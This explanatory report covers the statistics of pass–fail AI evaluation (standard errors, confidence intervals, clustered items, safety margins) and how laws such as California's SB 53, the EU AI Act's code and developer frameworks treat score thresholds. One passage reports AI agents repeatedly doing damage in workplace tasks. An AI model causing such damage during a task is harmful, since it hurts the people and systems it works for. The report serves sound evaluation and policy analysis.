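# Statistical standards for pass–fail decisions in AI evaluation

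## Why can a model pass a test one day and fail it the next?

A pass–fail decision in AI evaluation compares a model's test score with a threshold set beforehand. The result determines what happens next, such as whether the developer adds safeguards or holds back a release. These thresholds are increasingly common in laws and in AI companies' own safety frameworks. But a score is only an estimate, so a model close to the threshold can pass one day and fail the next by chance, without any change to the model. The chance of a wrong verdict is fairly simple to calculate, and for tests of ordinary size it is uncomfortably high.

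### The parts of a test

An *evaluation* gives a model questions or tasks and grades its responses. Each question or task is an *item*, and each attempt at an item is a *run* (or, where the context makes it clear, one pass through all the items). A person, a simple program or another language model grades each response. The *score* is usually the share of items that the model got right. GSM8K, for example, is a widely used set of school maths problems. According to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), its items are word problems, the grader checks whether the answer exactly matches the correct one, and the score represents "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

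A *threshold* is the level of a capability or failure rate at which a law or safety framework requires action. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets "alert thresholds" on its early-warning evaluations to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the developer's next risk assessment.

A regulator who tests a model on a hundred hacking tasks wants to know how it would do on hacking tasks of that kind in general, including ones nobody has written down. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the items in any one test as a sample from a "question universe". The *true rate* is the success or failure rate that the model would show over unlimited testing of the kind in question. The test score only estimates this rate, and chance affects the score in two ways. The sample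 may contain easier or harder items than the universe does on average, and the model may answer the same item differently on different attempts. To account for this second kind of variation, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the score on each item into its average over endless repeats and a random remainder.

An evaluator can also choose to measure only how well a model does on the items in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this "benchmark accuracy" and uses "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider pool of items the test represents. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it allows for the selection of items, and NIST notes that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is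 almost always what matters for a threshold in a law or safety framework.

The remaining random variation can be large. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often AI agents did damage in repeated runs of workplace tasks. One model, mistral-24b, did damage in 12 of 16 runs on one task, 10 of 16 on another and 4 of 16 on a third. Based on that last count, an auditor who ran the third task once would have had about a three-in-four chance of seeing no damage.

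### One model, one threshold, 100 items

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a class of dangerous tasks. A model's true rate is 45%, so the safeguards are unnecessary. The evaluator, who doesn't know the true rate, draws 100 independent items, runs the model once on each, and compares the score with 50%.

The typical distance between the score and the true rate that is due to chance is the *standard error*. For items marked simply right or wrong, Miller gives it as

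standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the rate and n the number of items. Here that is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 / 100, or 0.0497: about 5 percentage points. (In practice the evaluator has to put her observed score in place of p, which makes hardly any difference in the middle of the range.) The threshold is therefore only one standard error away from the truth. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries, supplies the exact figure: the model scores 50 or more 18.3% of the time.

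If the evaluator repeats the test with 100 new items, the chance that the two tests give opposite verdicts is 2 × 0.183 × 0.817, or about 30%, even though the model has not changed. With 1,000 items per test, that chance is much lower.

| True rate 45%, threshold 50% | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Range that holds about 95% of scores | 35% to 55% | 42% to 48% |
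| Chance of a score of 50% or more | 18.3% | 0.085% |
| Chance that two fresh tests disagree | 30% | 0.2% |

Using ten times as many items makes the standard error only about three times smaller, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of items. But the chance of a wrong verdict falls more than two-hundredfold, because the threshold is now over three standard errors from the model's true score, and scores rarely land that far away. These figures assume that the items are independent. When some are related, such as questions about the same text, the evaluator needs a larger, *clustered* standard error.

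### Two ways to be wrong

The wrong verdict in the example is a *false alarm*: the evaluator declares a model at or above a danger threshold when its true rate is below it. The opposite mistake is a *false clearance*, where she declares the model below the threshold and its true rate is at or above it. A model with a true rate of 55% would score 49 or less on 100 items about 13% of the time, and would go without the safeguards it needed. (The figure is a little lower than 18% because a score of exactly 50 counts as reaching the threshold.)

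Adding test items helps less the closer a model's true rate is to the threshold. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% should trigger the safeguards, yet it scores below 50% in 46% of tests with 100 items and in 49% of tests with 1,000. If the evaluator only checks which side of the threshold the score is on, the result for such a model is close to a coin toss at any test size. Other decision rules can shift the balance between missing models that should trigger the safeguards and flagging models that shouldn't.

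Wrongly passing a model and wrongly failing one seldom do equal harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a loss ratio, which is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. On that paper's reasoning, a regulator who has a ratio of 100 and starts out thinking safe and unsafe equally likely should pass a model only when the odds of its being unsafe have dropped to 1 in 100. A score a few points under the limit on a 100-item test is far too little evidence to lower the odds that much.

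A score that is high by chance leads to excess caution on a danger threshold, where a model passes by scoring low, but to misplaced trust on a reliability threshold, which a system must reach before someone may rely on it. Suppose the 50% in the example were a reliability threshold. The same model, with the same true rate of 45%, would still score 50 or more 18.3% of the time, but it would then pass even though its true rate is below the minimum.

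The wording of a metric determines whether a passing result must fall above or below the threshold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a system in which an AI and a human review tenders together. They were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases, against an acceptance limit of 5%, and the paper puts the rate below the limit with 95% confidence. A team could report the same result as 97.2% consistency against a minimum of 95%.

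### What a 95% confidence interval means

A *confidence interval* is a range computed so that it contains the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies. For a reasonably large test, the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Suppose the model in the example scores 52 out of 100 by chance. The interval is then about 42% to 62%, which contains the true rate of 45%. The threshold is also well inside the interval, so an evaluator who computed it would know that her test had not settled which side of the threshold the true rate is on.

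The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. That claim requires an assumption about how plausible the various rates were before the test, and an interval based on such an assumption is called a *credible interval*. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, considers the distinction largely irrelevant in practice and points out that the two kinds of interval are usually nearly the same on large datasets. That seems right for a benchmark with thousands of items, but the distinction can matter more in a test of 20 runs, where the evaluator's prior beliefs can affect the credible interval as much as the data do.

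A model's score on a fresh test of the same size will fall outside the first test's 95% interval about one time in six, because the second score also varies by chance.

The simple formula also breaks down on small tests. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, mistral-24b did no damage in 8 runs on each of several tasks. The formula then gives a standard error of 0, as if 8 clean runs had proved the model harmless, whereas the paper's intervals run from 0 to 36.9%. Even with a suitable method, the interval is still wide after 18 runs. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), a pilot study, GPT-4o completed 61% of its 18 runs, and the 95% interval for its failure rate was 20% to 61%. If the limit were 50% failures, that result would support neither a pass nor a fail.

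*Statistical significance* turns the same idea into a yes-or-no answer. A score differs significantly from a threshold, at the usual 5% level, when the score's 95% interval excludes the threshold. A score of 45% on 100 items has an interval of about 35% to 55%, so it is not significantly below 50%. The same score on 1,000 items has an interval of about 42% to 48%, so it is significantly below 50%. Two models differ significantly when the interval around the difference between their scores excludes zero. In Miller's invented example, one model is 2.5 points ahead on a maths test of 5,000 questions, with an interval of +1.2 to +3.8, and 3.1 points behind on a coding test of 164 questions, with an interval of −7.2 to +1.0. Only the maths difference is significant, although it is smaller. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal, or that a model sits on the threshold,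 because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

### Errors that more testing does not shrink

Everything so far concerns *random error*, which pushes scores up on some occasions and down on others, and averages out over many items. *Systematic error* pushes every score in the same direction. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) applies two related terms from measurement science to AI. Precision is the stability of repeated measurements, and accuracy is their closeness to the true value. A test can be precise without being accurate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure.

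In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns of two common sources of misleading scores. One is contamination. A model that saw the test items or their format in training may score higher than it would on unseen material. Bean and colleagues think this is likely for GSM8K, because models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same sort. The other is poor *elicitation*. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do, and if they do it badly, the score understates the model's capability.

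Suppose a model would complete 55% of the dangerous tasks with good prompts and tools, but completes only 45% with the evaluator's poor set-up. If she clears any model that scores below 50%, she will wrongly clear this one about 82% of the time with 100 items and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000. The extra items reduce random error, which makes the model less likely to reach 50% by chance. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out this mistake, since the usual formula allows only for random error.

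### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Arawjo writes that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical tests. The figure comes from a review by Bean and colleagues and is sound, with some qualifications. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, narrowed them by keyword and then with a language model, and had 29 experts select and code the final 445. Of these, 16.0%, or about 70 papers, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results", so a paper could qualify with error bars alone.

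The articles date from 2018 to 2024, and each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. As its authors acknowledge, the review leaves out benchmarks that industry laboratories released without formal peer review. It also did not set out to examine developers' safety reports, so it is better evidence of research habits than of how anyone decides a close case today. *EvalSafetyGap* fairly cautions that the 16% means many comparisons lack the analysis needed to support a strong claim, not that all the other reported differences are noise.

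Safety benchmarks in particular look little better. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. Yet 94% acknowledge uncertainty somewhere, mostly in a disclaimer. (The authors ask readers to treat their exact counts as indicative.)

Arawjo has lately seen more error bars in developers' charts, but nearly all of them show one standard error either side of the score. This is one researcher's impression, not a survey finding. A bar of that length captures the true value only about 68% of the time, though readers tend to assume it almost always does. In the worked example, a bar of one standard error around the score of 45 ends almost exactly at the threshold, while the 95% interval extends past it to nearly 55.

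## Which rules make a score count, and what do they say about uncertainty?

Very few laws compare a test score with a fixed number. The American state laws and the European Union's rules for advanced AI models mostly use computing power and revenue to decide which developers they cover, then require those developers to set their own capability thresholds, which is where test scores matter. None of these rules sets a confidence level, a minimum number of test items or the width of a safety margin, so two developers could treat the same score near a threshold in opposite ways and both claim to have followed the rules.

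### Most laws count computing power, not scores

California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a basic report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. Neither threshold depends on what a model can do, so a developer has these duties even if its model turns out to be harmless.

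Lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

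Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same two lines. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' legislation "substantially harmonized" and predicts that it will work as a national standard in practice.

The threshold in the EU's AI Act is lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Above that, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Compute is a proxy, because the Act defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these duties think it may soon be a poor proxy. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security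 Chapter*, they write that they had assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 providers, but some estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They want the European Commission to explore other thresholds, including ones related to capability.

That would make close scores affect who is covered at all, a problem that compute thresholds largely avoid. SB 53 gives some idea of why lawmakers like compute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test score does badly on both counts because it doesn't exist before training and outsiders have to repeat the test to check it.

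Estimates of training compute contain errors too. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models accept any estimation method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. With that tolerance, a provider whose estimate lies between about 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ can't be sure which side of the 10²⁵ threshold for coverage its model is on. Unlike the error in a score, this error doesn't come from sampling items, and better record-keeping reduces it. The Commission has not set a tolerance for error in the scores that are meant to reveal danger.

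The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Whether a system falls into this category depends mainly on its intended use.

| Rules | What brings a developer or system under them | Where a test score matters | Allowance for error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and its close equivalents in New York and Illinois | Training compute, with a revenue line for the heavier duties | Thresholds the developer sets | None stated |
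| EU AI Act, advanced general-purpose models | Training compute, as a presumption | Risk tiers the developer sets under the code of practice | An "appropriate" safety margin |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the intended use | Metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed before testing | None stated |

### State laws bind developers to their own thresholds

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses "thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The developer chooses the thresholds but must "comply with" its framework, so a score can have legal consequences if the framework attaches an action to it. For example, if a framework promises extra safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, a developer that measures 52% and releases the model without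 them would be breaking its framework and therefore the law. If the framework instead promised safeguards when "the overall evidence" showed a dangerous capability, a score of 52% would not by itself show a violation.

This gives developers a reason to prefer vague wording. A precise decision rule is easier to break, and the law does not require one.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer might announce that its model is below a 50% threshold after it scores 45% on 100 items, without mentioning that the 95% interval extends to nearly 55%. It is unclear whether a court would find that misleading, or reasonable given how rarely anyone in the field reports intervals. The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessment results but doesn't require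 any statistical content in them, so a developer can leave the interval out.

From January 2028, Illinois's law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with its framework and reporting duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies this as the biggest difference from the California and New York laws. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed it after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry.

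The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor can check the number of items and the confidence level only if the framework commits the developer to specific values. Illinois, like California, requires frameworks to describe how developers incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so a recognised standard for close decisions could enter the frameworks through this requirement.

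### The European code requires a safety margin of no particular size

The EU's rules are more detailed. They have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), they become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply, but signing is voluntary and adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models.

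Measure 4.1 of that chapter requires signatories to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

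It isn't clear whether a "measurable" tier has to be defined by a number. Elsewhere, the code allows signatories to express risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A tier could presumably be a percentage on a named test, or a description that experts judge a model to meet.

When a signatory applies its tiers, it must include a safety margin. The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of uncertainty in three areas:

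- the sources of risk, for example because capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example because of poor elicitation or the track record of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which someone may get around or switch off

The examples do not include sampling error, though it clearly counts as uncertainty in the assessment. The margin therefore has to cover chance as well as several systematic errors, and the code gives no method for adding them up.

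The missing number matters a great deal. The table shows how often the earlier model, whose true rate is exactly at a 50% threshold, would pass by luck under three possible margins.

| Score needed for clearance | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% (no margin) | 46% | 49% |
| 48% or less (2-point margin) | 38% | 11% |
| 40% or less (10-point margin) | 3% | Practically never |

A signatory could defend either the 2-point or the 10-point margin as appropriate, yet on a 100-item test this model would pass more than ten times as often with the 2-point margin. A regulator can't learn much from the size of the margin unless she also knows the size of the test. A 2-point margin offers some protection with 1,000 items but very little with 100.

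Under Measure 4.2 of the code, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. An inconclusive test shouldn't count as a pass under this wording, because signatories need a positive finding, although they make that finding themselves. If they haven't made it, or can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and assess it again. Reaching a tier doesn't automatically block release, since safeguards can make the remaining risk acceptable.

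The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, does see the reasoning. Each model report must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help a reader see what a test was like but are far too few to check its score, though the office can ask for more. If the grader had mismarked one response in ten, all five samples would be correctly marked 59% of the time.

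### When a new model counts as no more dangerous than an old one

The code comes closest to a statistical test in Appendix 2.2, on "similarly safe or safer" models. A signatory can compare a new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable, or one that was on the market before the code came out. If the new model qualifies for a given risk, the signatory can skip independent external evaluation of that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly update of the model report.

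To qualify, the new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

The phrase about the margin has at least two readings, and they lead to very different results. It could mean that the new model's measured score must not exceed the old one's by more than a trivial amount. That test is hard to pass even for a model that has not changed. Suppose both models have a true rate of 50% on each of five independent benchmarks with 100 items each. With no tolerance, the new model would score no higher than the old one on all five only about 4% of the time.

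On the other reading, the two models count as equal unless the new one scores significantly higher, so a higher score within the test's margin of error is acceptable. On 100 items, a difference between two scores near 50% has to reach about 14 points to be significant. A new model with a true rate of 60%, compared with a reference at 50%, would pass one such benchmark about 70% of the time. With 1,000 items, it would pass about once in 200 tests. Under this reading, a developer could pass more easily by running a smaller test, which can't be what the drafters wanted.

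The rest of the appendix suggests a stricter interpretation. Signatories must allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which only makes sense if a noisy test makes the condition harder to meet. A workable version would fix the largest acceptable increase beforehand and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie below it, as drug regulators do in non-inferiority testing. If the acceptable increase were one percentage point and the two models were really equal, even a 95% interval extending one point either side of the difference would need about 19,000 items per model near a rate of 50%. Fewer would do if both models answered the same items, because differences in difficulty would partly cancel out. The appendix allows signatories to disregard minor capability increases that don't materially increase the risk, so the tolerance could reasonably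 be larger than one point, but somebody has to choose it.

Small increases could also accumulate. The code does not expressly stop a model that qualified as similarly safe from later becoming a reference model, if it has completed the required assessment and the AI Office has its report. If each of ten successive models were one point more capable than the one before, each difference could look negligible even though the total increase was ten points. Also comparing every new model with the original reference would avoid this.

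### The code names statistical methods only as examples

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations in the full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary explains the three terms. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. External validity means that results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that the same data, methods and conditions produce consistent results.

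The entry on internal validity contains the code's only direct references to sampling statistics. A signatory may demonstrate internal validity by, for example, using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and *statistical power* (the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when it exists). The long list of examples also includes preventing test data from leaking into training and re-running evaluations under different conditions. None of these is compulsory on its own, and the code does not specify what a sample must be large enough to detect. A sample large enough to distinguish 30% from 50% can be much too small to distinguish 48% from 50%.

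The drafters used exact figures elsewhere. They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, require encryption with at least 256-bit security for certain model files, and describe one class of attacker as having a budget of up to €1 million. They may have been sensible not to impose one sample size on tests as different as a multiple-choice quiz and a week-long hacking exercise. But the differences between tests are a weaker reason for leaving out the tolerated chance of a false clearance, because that tolerance doesn't depend on the test's format.

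Even these loose requirements apply only to the full assessment, which signatories must carry out at least before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute. These evaluations need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, but their results can prompt a fuller assessment, so a false clearance could delay the better test that would have corrected it.

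The code could become stricter without being amended. It requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. The AI Office could argue that this already includes reporting confidence intervals and planning a test's size in advance, since the methods are old and freely available. Signatories must also record why they relied on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, so the office could ask them to justify a test's size. A signatory could reply that the glossary offers these methods only as examples.

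### "Probabilistic thresholds" for high-risk systems

Article 9(8) of the AI Act comes closer to a statistical rule. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. Setting the threshold in advance prevents a provider from moving it after seeing the score. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

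The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold." It might mean a limit on an error rate, such as no more than 5% wrong decisions, or a limit with a level of confidence, such as 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than 5%. A hiring tool that made 4 mistakes in 100 test cases would meet the first version but fail the second, since the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 1% to 10%. Technical standards could settle which is meant, but until they do, providers choose for themselves.

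### Company thresholds are mostly descriptions

The laws refer to thresholds that developers set, so what counts as crossing a threshold depends largely on the wording of company frameworks. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly describe a dangerous ability in words.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In biology and chemistry, it reaches High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. No score corresponds directly to either description. The Critical level for AI self-improvement does include a number, since one criterion is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. But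 this isn't a score on a set of test items, and it's hard to see how anyone would calculate its standard error.

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are descriptions too, such as giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company also sets alert thresholds on its early-warning tests. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before the February 2026 rewrite described one threshold as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It did set numerical triggers for a thorough assessment, such as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

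All three companies make the final decision internally. At OpenAI, a staff Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. Google DeepMind relies on internal governance bodies.

There is a good argument for stating thresholds in words, since a fixed score on a fixed test goes out of date quickly, and a model can pass a benchmark by a wide margin without being able to carry out an attack in the real world. But an evaluator then has to make two inferences, first from the model's score to its true rate on the test, and then from that rate to whether the model has the ability the framework describes. Statistics can quantify the uncertainty of the first inference, while the second is a matter of judgement. When a framework combines the two in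 a single verdict, a reader can't tell whether a close case depended on chance or on expert opinion.

### Official guidance stops short of the decision

Guidance documents could supply what the laws and frameworks leave out. RAND, an American research organisation, published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* in May 2025, two months before the EU finished its code. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The paper collects practices from fields such as statistics, psychology and economics that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the three qualities the code requires. It arranges them by stage of evaluation, from design to documentation. These are suggestions, so providers can choose which to adopt, if any.

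In the United States, NIST has drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and describes its purpose as encouraging voluntary use of consistent practices. NIST does not seem to have published a final version yet. Under the draft, evaluators first define the objective of a test and then choose a benchmark that meets it. This is useful for pass–fail decisions because a benchmark built to rank models may have few items near the threshold. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to treat reliability as a main objective alongside accuracy. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers how to calculate the uncertainty of a score.

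NIST has also announced a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the agency warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has relatively few datasets and tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published its guide to automated evaluations in July 2026. It is the most recent of these documents and has the widest official backing, but it does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator who follows it closely and gets a score of 45% against a threshold of 50% still has no official advice on whether the model has passed. The guide also leaves out tests in which people try to break a model's safeguards, and it refers evaluators of AI agents to other documents for problems such as reliability and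 the design of the test environment. These exclusions cover much of the testing that matters for danger thresholds.

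## How is the margin of error of a score calculated?

The margin of error is the distance from a score to either end of its confidence interval, usually 1.96 standard errors. If a test has several hundred unrelated items, an evaluator can calculate it with a one-line formula. If the items are related or there are few of them, that formula usually makes the interval too narrow, so a score near the pass mark can look like a clear pass or fail when it isn't.

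Most recent work on the subject builds on or disputes Miller's November 2024 paper. Others had already called for error bars, but Miller, who works at Anthropic, provided a full set of formulas for language model evaluations, many of them long familiar in the social sciences. Researchers had usually just printed the highest score in bold. Miller argues that evaluations are experiments and that researchers should analyse them as such.

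### Independent items

The formula for items marked right or wrong, √( p × (1 − p) / n ), is a special case of a more general one:

standard error = √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) ) / √n

Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of items. In words, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items.

The general formula matters when graders give partial marks. Suppose half of 100 answers score 0.4 and the other half 0.6. The standard error is 1 percentage point, but the right-or-wrong formula would give 5. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, where it made some of the confidence intervals too wide.

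When two models answer the same items, the evaluator should subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and calculate the standard error of those differences, so that the effect of items being hard or easy for both models cancels out. If the two sets of item scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, this halves the variance (the square of the standard error). (Miller's example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.) On 100 items with scores near 50%, the smallest significant difference drops from about 14 points to about 10. A regulator judging whether a new model is "similarly safe" under the EU code therefore has good reason to ask for item-by-item results as well as the two overall scores.

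### Items that belong together

Reading tests usually ask several questions about each text. A model that misunderstands a text may get all of them wrong, so five questions on one text reveal less than five questions on five texts. The same goes for several hacking tasks on one simulated network. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for every pair of items in the same group, or *cluster*:

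clustered standard error = √( SE² + Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) / n² )

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different items i and j within the same cluster.

Suppose an evaluator sets a pass threshold of 50% and asks a model five questions on each of 100 texts. The model gets 45% of the 500 questions right. If she treats the questions as independent, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 40.6% to 49.4%, so the model seems to be below the threshold.

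Now she adds the pairs. Each text has 20 ordered pairs of questions, for 2,000 in all. A pair contributes 0.55 × 0.55 if the model got both questions right, 0.45 × 0.45 if it got both wrong, and −0.55 × 0.45 if it got only one right. When answers on the same text are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel out. When they have a correlation of 0.5, the average contribution is half of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.124. The contributions then sum to 247.5, and dividing by 500² gives 0.00099, twice the ordinary variance of 0.000495. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of these two variances, or 3.9 points. The interval now runs from 37.4% to 52.6%, which includes the threshold.

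If clusters are of equal size, the evaluator can use a shortcut from survey research and multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster.

| Correlation within a text | Standard error | 95% interval | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 points | 40.6% to 49.4% | 500 |
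| 0.1 | 2.6 points | 39.8% to 50.2% | 357 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 points | 37.4% to 52.6% | 167 |
| 1 | 5.0 points | 35.2% to 54.8% | 100 |

A correlation of 0.08 is enough to bring the threshold inside the interval. At a correlation of 1, the four extra questions on each text add no information.

The effect of clustering varies a lot across real benchmarks. Miller calculated the clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three of them. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. DROP's questions therefore give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. Miller concludes that the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading tests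 are probably too narrow.

The clustered formula needs a fair number of clusters to work well. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small maths model on 100 problems at a time from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that contains many variants of each problem template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 100 different templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the same width, so its *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, raised coverage only to 85%.

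The results were even worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. With 40 tasks from two projects, the intervals made by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time. With 40 tasks from one project, they never contained it, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ.

Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as a pilot test or the published results of earlier models, and then applying the shortcut. For the 10 templates, this raised the standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage on the concentrated tests rose to between 93% and 98%. The method should be practical for a regulator, since ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one. It is less reliable for a particular model, because the correlation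 differs between models.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a cluster. Qiu grouped the problems in another maths benchmark by subject and difficulty and found what looked like strong clustering, with a correlation of 0.40. But the extra variation disappeared once every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. An evaluator who fixes the mix in advance therefore doesn't need to widen the interval to account for chance differences in the mix.

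### These items, or all items of the kind?

The margin of error also depends on whether the score estimates what NIST calls benchmark accuracy or what it calls generalized accuracy. An estimate of benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model may answer differently on another attempt, while an estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which items are in the test.

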